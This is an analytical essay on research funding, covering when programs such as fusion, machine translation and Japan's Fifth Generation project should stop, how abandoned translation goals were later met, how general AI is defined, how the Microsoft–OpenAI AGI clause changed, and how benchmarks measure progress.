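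A rival's announcement does much more to explain why programs started or grew than why they stopped. Japan's 1981 plan helped bring about both Strategic Computing and Alvey. Fear of the Soviet Union helped raise early American fusion budgets, which leveled off after 1958, when the Soviet program turned out to be no more advanced. The Human Brain Project didn't keep its full budget, even though the United States had launched a rival brain program at about the same time.

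A second purpose seems to best explain why some programs survived bad news. NIF served the weapons laboratories, ITER served diplomacy, and American magnetic fusion continued as plasma science. But ALPAC proposed linguistics as a second purpose for language research, and British researchers proposed better programming languages as one for their work, and neither proposal saved most of the research. The difference may be that the weapons program already had a budget and a use for NIF's experiments, whereas linguistics and programming had no comparable sponsor. With this refinement, the explanation fits all nine cases fairly well, but it was devised after looking at them, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

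### Did any funder have a stopping rule?

None of the government funders decided in advance what result would end the program, though several came close. Spitzer assumed that fusion research would stop if plasma proved hard to confine, but his assumption did not bind the government. The 1976 fusion plan provided only for a reassessment if tokamaks did poorly. DARPA's speech specification defined success and set a deadline, but did not specify how success or failure would affect later funding.

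The closest thing to a stopping rule is the fusion company Helion's deal with its private investors, which makes part of their funding depend on performance targets. Missing those targets would limit further payments but would not necessarily end the company.

Writing such a rule requires a measure that funders and researchers both trust. Fusion had one in the triple product, so Congress could have tied budgets to reaching a given value by a given year. The Science Research Council had nothing comparable for robots. A rule based on a poor measure might be worse than none. If the council had required a chess program to beat a master by 1978, it would have learned about chess but perhaps very little about intelligence. Funders and researchers also both have a reason to avoid precise rules, which take away their discretion.

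### Why bad news can bring more money

People sometimes put more into a failing course of action because they chose it, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. The classic experiment on this, Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), was about research budgets.

Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive an extra $10 million for research and development. The others read that a previous officer had made the choice. All of them then saw sales and earnings for the next five years, which showed the chosen division either improving or declining. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

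Students who had made a choice that turned out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave it roughly $8 million to $9 million. Personal responsibility made the difference. Students who had inherited the bad choice saw the same figures but did not conclude that the struggling division needed more research money.

The participants were students with imaginary money and a few pages of information, so the size of the effect may not carry over to governments. But Congress behaved similarly in 1976, when it gave fusion more money after the dates slipped. The Commission's first reaction to the open letter, a declaration of confidence, also fits this pattern. Escalation is not the only possible explanation in either case. In 1976, for example, tokamaks were improving quickly and oil was expensive.

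If responsibility is the problem, a funder should ask someone who did not make the original choice to judge the program. ALPAC, Lighthill and the brain project's mediators all came from outside the programs they judged, and all recommended large changes. MITI's invited guests, most of them friends of the Fifth Generation project, asked for more. These cases seem to support using outside judges, but a funder that has begun to lose faith may also be more likely to ask an outsider. Several American agencies were leaving machine translation before ALPAC reported, and the British council had given Lighthill some direction.

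### The case for patience

Continuing after a disappointment can also be sensible, because research produces information that the funder can use later. Suppose a first stage costs $10 million and will show whether an idea works, and the idea has a one-in-five chance of working. If it works, a second stage costing $100 million will produce something worth $300 million.

A funder that commits to both stages at the start spends $110 million for an average return of 0.2 × 300, or $60 million, and so expects to lose $50 million. A funder that pays for the second stage only after a good result expects

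−10 + 0.2 × (300 − 100) = +30

or a gain of $30 million. Four times in five the first stage will fail, and people may call it a waste, but it was worth buying. The gain depends entirely on being willing to stop. If the funder always finds a reason to go on, it is back to losing $50 million on average.

The calculation also shows how much a funder can lose by stopping too soon. If the first stage is so short that half of the good ideas look bad, the chance of going on to a successful second stage falls from one in five to one in ten, and the expected gain falls from $30 million to $10 million. It is especially bad to stop after paying for an experiment but before running it, as the Department of Energy did with Livermore's mirror machine.

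Real programs are harder to divide up because nobody knows the odds of success, and a team that disperses after a stop may take years to rebuild. Sutherland made a similar point about Britain, where so little good basic AI research was being done that hardly anyone could train the next researchers. That is a reason to keep a small group going when a large program ends, which costs much less than continuing the whole program.

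Stages are also useful only if a funder learns something at the end of each one that could change its mind. MITI planned the Fifth Generation project in three stages, but the main measure it could check was the speed of the machines, which kept rising. The argument over the second of the Human Brain Project's four stages came early enough to change the goal while most of the money was still unspent. But the scientists forced a decision before the Commission's planned review took place, by writing a letter in which they threatened to stay away.

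## Were the abandoned goals reached later?

Computers now translate ordinary text between many major languages about as well as professional translators, and they do most of what the Fifth Generation planners promised for the 1990s. But they use different methods from the ones the American agencies and the Japanese government had funded.

### Rules after ALPAC

In its 1966 report, ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2005) describes how groups in Canada, France and Germany carried on after most American funding ended. In 1970 the US Air Force installed SYSTRAN, a new program that translated with large dictionaries and hand-written rules. The Commission of the European Communities installed it in 1976. That same year, Météo, a system from Montreal University, began translating Canadian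 weather reports, which have a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases.

The main customers also changed from American readers of Russian science to multilingual governments and exporting companies, which from the mid-1970s needed more translation than their translators could supply.

In the 1980s the European Communities funded Eurotra, a large machine translation project, and the Japanese government funded another, Mu, at Kyoto University. Both relied on rules for analyzing a sentence and rebuilding it in another language. Eurotra ended in the early 1990s without a system that the Commission's translators could use. Makoto Nagao, who led Mu, came to believe that nobody could write a complete and consistent set of rules. In 1984 he proposed that computers translate by analogy with stored examples instead.

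### Translation by counting

Researchers at IBM went further and left out grammar altogether. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) treated every English sentence as a possible translation of every French one and had a computer look for the most probable. For each candidate, the computer multiplied the probability that the English sentence would be translated as the French one by the probability that anyone would write the English sentence at all.

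Suppose the French is *la maison bleue*. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Probability of the French, given this English | Probability of this English | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the house blue | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.00000002 |
| the blue house | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

"The house blue" matches the French word order better, but English speakers hardly ever write it, so "the blue house" scores 50 times higher. The computer doesn't need a rule for where English adjectives go.

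The probabilities came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law are published in English and French. Brown and colleagues extracted about three million pairs of sentences. In one experiment, they first treated all 9,000 French words as equally likely translations of each of 9,000 English words. The computer used these guesses to estimate which words matched in 40,000 sentence pairs, used the matches to improve the guesses, and repeated the process. It found that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*. It also found that the most likely translation of "hear" is *bravo*, which is rarely correct outside parliament, where English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

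Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a Chinese book might be regarded as an English book in code. Hutchins (1999) writes that translation researchers very soon recognized this as a fallacy. Yet IBM later did something quite similar with its formula, treating the French as a scrambled message and looking for the English behind it.

Many specialists still thought the statistical approach was wrong. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) quotes an anonymous conference reviewer who rejected the IBM group's paper in 1988, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". In *Developments in MT Research in the US* (Wilks, 1993), Yorick Wilks granted that the IBM system had done better than many skeptics expected, but it had not equalled SYSTRAN. A funder who compared the two systems that year would have had good reason to drop the statistical method. By the 2000s, however,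 methods based on large collections of text dominated the research, according to Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them gradually until the program's output fits a set of examples. In 2014 researchers at Google and the University of Montreal trained networks to translate whole sentences. In each network, one part turned the original sentence into lists of numbers, and another wrote the translation one word at a time. The Montreal network also calculated which original words mattered most for each new word. Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016.

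In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design they tested mainly on translation. Nearly all current language models use it. These models are trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and they can translate although nobody designed them only for that.

Language models also overcome Bar-Hillel's objection, which IBM's 1990 system had not answered. That system scored English using pairs of neighboring words, and no neighboring word shows which kind of pen can hold a toy box. Nobody wrote the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need, but a network trained to predict words in billions of sentences about boxes, pens and children learns a good deal about their sizes. His own example is no longer a fair test because current models have almost certainly seen it in training, but they also handle new sentences of the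 same kind.

### How good is translation now?

The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, runs a shared evaluation every year. For most languages in 2025, professional translators marked the errors in each passage and scored it from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. In ten of those it matched or beat the human translation. Some of the average scores were:

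| From English into | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

In ALPAC's experiment, the worst human translation clearly beat the best machine. However, the 2025 comparison makes the machines look a little better than they are. The human translators were professionals, but their work did not get the checking that a published book or a sworn translation would. The judges also made mistakes. A researcher who re-examined the Serbian results found that they had failed to flag nonexistent words and had marked correct passages as errors. Her own scoring still put Gemini slightly ahead of the human translation.

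The success is far from general. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. The human translation scored no better, and the judges agreed with one another less than for any other language where the organizers measured agreement, so the judging may be part of the problem.

Automatic scores can also be badly wrong. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, a mistake that automatic measures would probably miss. Shy-hunyuan-MT's builders had also used such measures in training it. *North Small Translate* (2026), a description of a newer system, says that traditional measures no longer follow human judgment well, and uses a language model as a judge instead.

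WMT's organizers keep making the test harder. In 2025 they deliberately selected difficult documents, and they planned to test whether systems follow instructions about tone and preserve spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu" (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the 2026 scores from human judges and found that translations people wrote from scratch ranked first among 44 entries. The ranking is rough, because judges did not score every entry on the same passages, and the human translations covered only six of the sixteen language pairs studied. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents, but 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots.

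None of this tests exactly what the American agencies wanted, which was Russian science in English. The 2025 language pairs did not include Russian into English. WMT (2025) describes general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, but says that translation in science, finance and law, where terms must be exact and consistent, is "far from being solved". A scientist can now find out what a Russian article says in seconds, so ALPAC's "useful" translation exists. It is less certain that fully automatic translation is good enough for a scientific publisher to print unchecked.

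### The Fifth Generation's wish list

Few of the practical goals in the 1981 plan came with a full test, so "met" in the table means that ordinary users can now get the service the planners described.

| Goal in 1981 | Late 2026 | What achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in everyday language | Met | Language models |
| Typing from speech | Met for ordinary speech in major languages | Statistics, then neural networks, trained on recordings |
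| Translation at 30 percent of the human cost | Met for major languages | Neural networks trained on text |
| Programs written from plain-language requests | Met for many kinds of program, though programmers still check important ones | Language models |
| Go at strong amateur level | Far exceeded in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a leading professional | Neural networks combined with search |

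The broader social goals have not all been reached. Japan still imports most of its food, for instance, and computers alone were never likely to change that.

Logic programming played almost no part in these successes, but it survived as a specialist tool. Engineers at the telephone company Ericsson wrote the first version of Erlang, a language for telephone exchanges, in Prolog. IBM used Prolog to analyze the grammar of questions in Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Programmers still use related languages for scheduling and for finding faults in software, where a problem has definite rules and the answer must obey all of them.

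The Japanese planners were right that intelligent programs would need much faster machines with many processors working at once. But they wanted machines built for reasoning rather than arithmetic, and neural networks run almost entirely on arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The chips that made neural networks practical were first developed for computer graphics.

### Bad methods and impossible goals

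Translation and most of the Fifth Generation's practical goals proved reachable, though not with the methods of the time. So the failure of those methods was only weak evidence that the goals were unreachable, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that a goal is reachable at all. If it is, the funder gives the current method a one-in-ten chance of getting there. The method fails. The chance that the goal is reachable is now

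(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.95 = 0.47

The chance that the goal is reachable has dropped only from 50 percent to 47. But if the funder had been 90 percent sure that the method would reach any reachable goal, the same failure would cut the chance to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9 percent. A failure counts against a goal only to the extent that people had good reason to expect success. The next twelve years should therefore have shaken the optimists of 1954 more than anyone who had doubted the rules from the start.

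Stopping a program could still be right even if its goal was reached later. A funder pays particular people to try a particular method over the next few years, and the goal's distant prospects don't make that work a better investment. An agency that had kept funding translation rules in 1966 would have waited more than twenty years for IBM's experiments and about fifty for neural translation, and neither grew out of the rules. ALPAC was too pessimistic about rough translation, as the Air Force's use of SYSTRAN soon showed, but it was right that the methods it examined were not about to replace translators.

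### What did stopping cost?

The cuts slowed the work under way. In 1971 Lehmann and Stachowitz found that few groups had received any support in the previous five years. Most could do little more than update their old systems, usually by improving the dictionaries. With more money, practical rule-based systems would probably have spread sooner.

It is harder to argue that the cuts delayed the statistical method. Researchers had dropped Weaver's idea long before ALPAC met, and the specialists consulted in 1971 did not ask to revive it. They agreed that "the essential remaining problem is language", and the study's recommendations were all about research on language. One of the specialists, Paul Garvin, who had worked on the 1954 demonstration, expected acceptable translations within five to ten years if the research was funded. Extra funding would almost certainly have paid for more work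 on grammar. Europe and Japan funded large translation projects in the 1980s that produced mostly rule-based systems, which is something like a natural experiment. The best evidence that the cuts did delay the statistical method is Nagao's proposal, because he had learned what rules could not do from his experience of a well-funded project.

Brown and colleagues blamed the delay on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, and noted that computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950. Their experiment with 9,000 words in each language required estimating some 81 million numbers. At four bytes each, these would fill 324 million bytes, and they said the computers of 1990 had hundreds of millions of bytes of storage. The specialists of 1971 thought that computers no longer posed major problems, which may have been true for the rule-based systems whose needs they were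 considering.

The shortage of text is a less convincing excuse. IBM's experiment used about 800,000 words in each language, and in the mid-1960s the Air Force's translation service in Ohio translated that much in about eight days. Storing the Russian with the corrected English would have provided enough data for a small statistical experiment. But no computer of the time could have done much with it, and hardly anyone wanted to try. ALPAC's report probably delayed the statistical approach by a few years at most.

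The ALPAC report may have done more harm through what it recommended. The blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges* (2008) argues that ALPAC predicted the future "exactly wrong". The committee had expected computers to transform linguistics, but in 2008 most linguists still worked without them, while statistical translation was making remarkable progress. This criticism is a little harsh, since the committee also wanted translation experiments to continue. Still, the breakthrough came from engineers who had worked on speech recognition, and more money for speech research might have brought it sooner than more money for linguistics or translation.

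### Goals that nobody reached

No one has a full list of abandoned goals, so the share that people eventually reached is unknown. People like to retell stories about goals that experts wrote off and someone later achieved, but they have less reason to retell stories about goals that no one reached. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered airplane, and from 1962 to 1983 it tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds. Nobody has achieved either goal since.

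Whether a goal counts as failed also depends on when the assessment is written. In 2010 a historian could fairly have described human-quality translation and easy conversation with computers as failed promises. Some goals that look hopeless now may also be reached later, while others will remain unmet.

Neural networks trained on huge amounts of text achieved translation, conversation and programming, all within about a decade. Because one method achieved all three, they are closer to one case than to three as evidence of how often abandoned goals turn out to be reachable.

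## How is general AI defined, and what do its funders go by?

Several companies whose neural networks now translate and converse say they are working toward general AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI. Researchers define it differently, so the same system can meet one definition and fail another. In 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a contract depend on general AI. They changed the test for it twice, then stopped tying payments to technical progress. Investors mostly go by revenue, usage and expected profit, which they can follow without deciding what general AI is.

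In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They wanted to get back to building broadly capable machines, but they had no test for one.

### What would count as general AI?

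OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind liked that this definition concerns what a system can do rather than how it works, and that economic value offers a possible yardstick. But they also pointed out that some abilities have no clear price, and that a capable system may earn nothing if laws or customs keep it out of use.

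The word "most" is also ambiguous, because work can be measured by wages or by number of jobs. If desk jobs made up 40 percent of jobs but earned 60 percent of wages, a program that outperformed people at every desk job would outperform them at most work by the first measure but not by the second. The target may also move. When machines make a kind of work almost free, as they have with rough translation, people can no longer earn much by doing it, and more of the economy's value lies in the work machines still do badly. Machines could therefore keep taking over work for decades without ever reaching "most".

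OpenAI has not kept to one description either. OpenAI (2019) described a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and do so in more fields than any one person. That is much harder than outperforming people at ordinary jobs. By 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thought of general AI as "a moment in time".

Morris and colleagues proposed levels instead of a single threshold. They rated systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do that well). The table shows the levels for general systems. The standard for the top level comes from *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

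| Level | Standard on most non-physical tasks | General systems at this level in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

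The levels help explain why people disagree about whether general AI already exists. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it did, because chatbots could already do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues put their standard at the "emerging" level and OpenAI's three levels higher, at "virtuoso". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the paper's account of what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

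The levels did not come with a list of tasks. Without one, nobody can say what "most" tasks are, or find the 50th percentile of the people who do them. In March 2026, the DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning and social cognition. They want evaluators to give people and machines the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, and to report a profile across the ten faculties rather than one number. Their example profiles are of hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are still missing for several faculties, including learning and attention.

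The 2026 proposal also changes the comparison group. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes code is measured against programmers. The new group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, most of whom have presumably never written a program. A system could beat the median person in this group at many tasks and still fall short of "competent" on the 2023 scale.

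### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific definition of general AI so far. It calls an AI general if it can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI. The paper breaks this standard down using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from patterns in people's scores on many kinds of mental test.

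A system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a system that earns all 100 counts as general AI. The points for each ability are divided among its parts. Reading and writing, for example, has 1 point for recognizing letters and words, and 3 each for reading comprehension, writing and correct usage. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, earned 6 of these 10 points, with 0 for recognition, 2 for comprehension, 3 for writing and 1 for usage. It lost points partly because it had trouble identifying the letters in words and could not process long documents. GPT-5, released in 2025, earned all 10.

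| Ability | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding to a list of numbers and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
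| Long-term memory retrieval | Answering from memory without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech and repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, drawing circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are more than a year old, and companies have since released much stronger models. The scores still show what kind of measure this is.

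The total depends heavily on how the ability scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and warn that a system with 90 points could still have a kind of amnesia. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44. If the total were simply the score of the weakest ability, both models would score 0, and the total would show no progress between them. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits the weakest-ability rule better than the equal weights they chose.

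The paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions so that companies can't simply train a model on the answers. As a result, people have to do the grading, and two graders may give the same system different scores. A perfect score requires mastery of all ten abilities, which many well-educated adults would presumably lack, though the paper gives no human scores for comparison. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier measures of general AI as a group for the same omission.

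A deeper doubt is whether tests designed for humans can measure a machine's general ability. A person who does well on one mental test usually does well on others, so a few hours of testing reveal a good deal about what else that person can do. That link may not hold for machines, and Mitchell says that a machine with a good test score can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do. The ten abilities are therefore a proxy measure, and the reason for trusting it comes from research on people.

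A system could also meet either this definition or the Charter's without meeting the other. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, so a system with 100 points might be unable to do a plumber's job or a tax lawyer's. A system that remembered nothing from one day to the next might still outperform people at most paid work by keeping good notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a "contortion" that hides a weakness, but an employer might not care.

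### The case against general AI as a goal

Some critics object to the idea of general AI itself rather than to a particular definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in their abilities, education and tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) contends that human intelligence is not truly general, so a human standard can't define generality. Both objections are fair as philosophy, but they matter less to a funder, because a somewhat arbitrary standard can still work if it is the same for everyone, as it is in a driving test.

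Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue on more practical grounds that the term creates an "illusion of consensus", so people with quite different goals never argue about which goals deserve funding. They say it also makes research harder to refute, because a researcher with a vague goal can decide after an experiment what the result supports. And developers who promise generality can put off deciding what their system is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a product meant for every purpose has no standard conditions to test it under.

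They also worry that if nobody has to justify the goal, incentives and luck may determine it. Their example is the long period when researchers neglected neural networks while the AI industry invested in expert systems, which also impressed supporters of the Fifth Generation project. They want the field to pursue many specific goals, spread its computing power among several approaches, and let users and experts from other disciplines help choose the goals.

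Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition would fix most of these problems, though they concede that they can't rule it out, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of them. They think people attach so many hopes and fears to "intelligence" and "generality" that they would still read more into the term "general AI" than any definition allowed.

Another reply is that a goal can guide work by giving it a direction, even without a finish line. Morris and colleagues similarly recommend defining a path to general AI rather than a single endpoint, much as engineers use levels of driving automation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in a system's expected performance over all computable tasks, or some other very broad set. Nobody could test a system on all those tasks, and the paper calls the score hypothetical, but the score still describes a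 direction for progress.

People who disagreed about what counts as general AI could still agree that OpenAI had moved toward it with GPT-5, which scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven. Any choice of weights that counts at least one of those seven makes GPT-5 the more general system. When a new model is better at mathematics but worse at remembering, whether it is closer to general AI depends on the weights. Even when progress is clear, a funder can't tell from it how far there is to go or when to give up.

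The history of translation gives some support to both sides. The researchers who developed the transformer tested it mainly on translation, a specific goal of the kind that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. But general-purpose models have since overtaken the systems built only to translate. A funder who had always insisted on specific goals would probably have got the transformer, but might have been slow to fund the general-purpose models built on it.

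### A contract that depended on general AI

Researchers can work toward an undefined goal, but writing a contract about one is much harder. Microsoft and OpenAI tried in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said in its announcement that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the licenses were meant to fund the work on general AI.

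The deal therefore had to distinguish general AI, which Microsoft could not sell, from the technology it could. The 36-page contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined general AI in almost exactly the Charter's words. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, says an agreement like this needs "something a little more concrete".

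The contract also let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached general AI. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had, because Microsoft's commercial rights would then lapse. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the company was close to being able to declare general AI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. Each man's view suited his company, though both may have been sincere.

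In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to define general AI by profit. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would have general AI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect to be profitable until 2029, as Digital Watch's *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement* notes.

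This is a poor definition of general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The test could also miss a truly general system, because the company that owned it might earn little if its rivals had one too. The definition makes more sense as a contract term. Microsoft wanted to keep its access until it had its money back with a large profit, and the number more or less guaranteed that. The companies had used the name of the research goal for a condition about repayment. Someone would still have had to judge whether a system had the "ability" to earn profits that it had not yet earned.

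In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of general AI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel or what standard they would apply. The companies also made such a declaration less consequential by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not general AI arrived first.

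| Terms | What would count as general AI | Who would decide | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not reported | Microsoft's access |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition, not given in the announcement | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusive rights, some research rights, and the end of OpenAI's payments |
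| April 2026 | No longer matters for payments | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

On April 27, 2026, the companies replaced most of this with dates. OpenAI (2026) says it will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. The share is 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but other cloud companies can now also sell OpenAI's products. Willison concludes that the clause about general AI is no longer in effect.

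The vagueness of the goal may not have ended the clause, since the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through more cloud companies. Still, a condition that caused little trouble in 2019, when general AI seemed far off and the clause helped to close a deal, became a problem once one side thought general AI might be near and billions of dollars depended on it. Microsoft's contract with the fusion company Helion should be easier to settle, because a meter can show whether Helion has delivered its electricity.

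### What investors go by now

By October 2025, Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and its 27 percent stake was worth about $135 billion on paper, although no one had declared that general AI had been achieved. Such a valuation is investors' guess about future profits, based on what a company sells, how fast its sales and user numbers are growing, and what the service costs to run.

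If 27 percent of OpenAI was worth $135 billion, the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If shareholders eventually want profits of 5 percent a year on that value, OpenAI will have to earn about $25 billion a year. It would then take four years to earn the $100 billion that the two companies once used as their test for general AI. A shareholder can expect those profits without having an opinion on whether the products are general AI.

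Revenue has an advantage over most of the measures earlier funders used. Each sale is a small use test, because the customer has compared the product with another way of doing the job, or with not doing it. ALPAC had to calculate whether bad translations were worth their readers' time, but today's customers can judge for themselves and cancel if the product isn't worth paying for. Revenue is less informative when a company sells below cost to attract users, or when its customers are spending money that it invested in them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned more than a quarter of OpenAI.

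A company's value can also change for reasons unrelated to its research. Suppose investors expect a profit of $100 billion in ten years. If they could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, that profit is worth about $61 billion today. If they could earn 8 percent, it is worth only about $46 billion. A rise in interest rates can therefore cut a company's value by a quarter even when its research goes as planned, so the value is at best a noisy measure of progress.

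Economic growth is no better a guide, because it partly measures spending rather than usefulness. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Productivity gains would better measure whether AI helps people get things done.

### Customers, lenders and agencies

A government agency that pays for a distant goal usually gets nothing it can use until the end or close to it. For example, a fusion machine that releases less energy than it consumes produces no electricity to sell. An AI company, by contrast, can sell a system that is far from general AI if it writes code or answers questions well enough that someone will pay for it. The company then doesn't need a committee to renew its budget each year, and no one has to say how far away the goal is.

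This arrangement also changes what researchers work on. Customers pay for what helps them this year, which may or may not lead toward general AI. OpenAI gave this as its reason in 2019 for not wanting to build a product, though it later built one of the most popular products in the world. If customers want faster answers and a more pleasant tone, a company may assign its best people to those and postpone work on a problem such as long-term memory. But if customers keep complaining that a system forgets what they told it yesterday, the company has a good reason to work on memory.

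Sales may not pay for everything, though. OpenAI already had paying customers when it forecast that it would not make a profit until 2029. A company in that position has to raise the rest from shareholders or lenders, who will want to know when to expect profits.

Lenders can stop lending for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. A company that has borrowed $100 billion at 5 percent pays $5 billion a year in interest. If it has to replace those loans when lenders want 8 percent, it pays $8 billion, and it may find the extra $3 billion by cutting research that is going well. A new law on data centers or unrelated trouble at a bank could have the same effect.

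Investors may even leave because the research has succeeded. If several companies reach the same ability within a few months, customers can use competing offers to bargain for lower prices, which may fall close to the cost of running the models. The public would then get a very capable technology cheaply, which a government agency could count as a great success. But the shareholders who paid for the research would earn little from it and might not fund the next round.

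Conversely, a company whose research has stalled can keep growing for years if its existing products are useful and many people haven't tried them yet.

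## What do current tests show about progress toward general AI?

In October 2025, the best AI agent matched the original professionals on 2.5 percent of a set of real freelance jobs. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3 percent. Other tests also show fast progress, but they give very different impressions of how much remains. Unlike the triple product in fusion, no current measure of AI has a known threshold tied to the goal.

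### Freelance jobs

The freelance jobs come from the *Remote Labor Index*, which is close to a use test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work from freelancers, along with the clients' instructions and any files the job needed. The 240 projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The professionals took 29 hours per project on average, though half of the projects took less than 12. The mean price was $633 and the median was $200.

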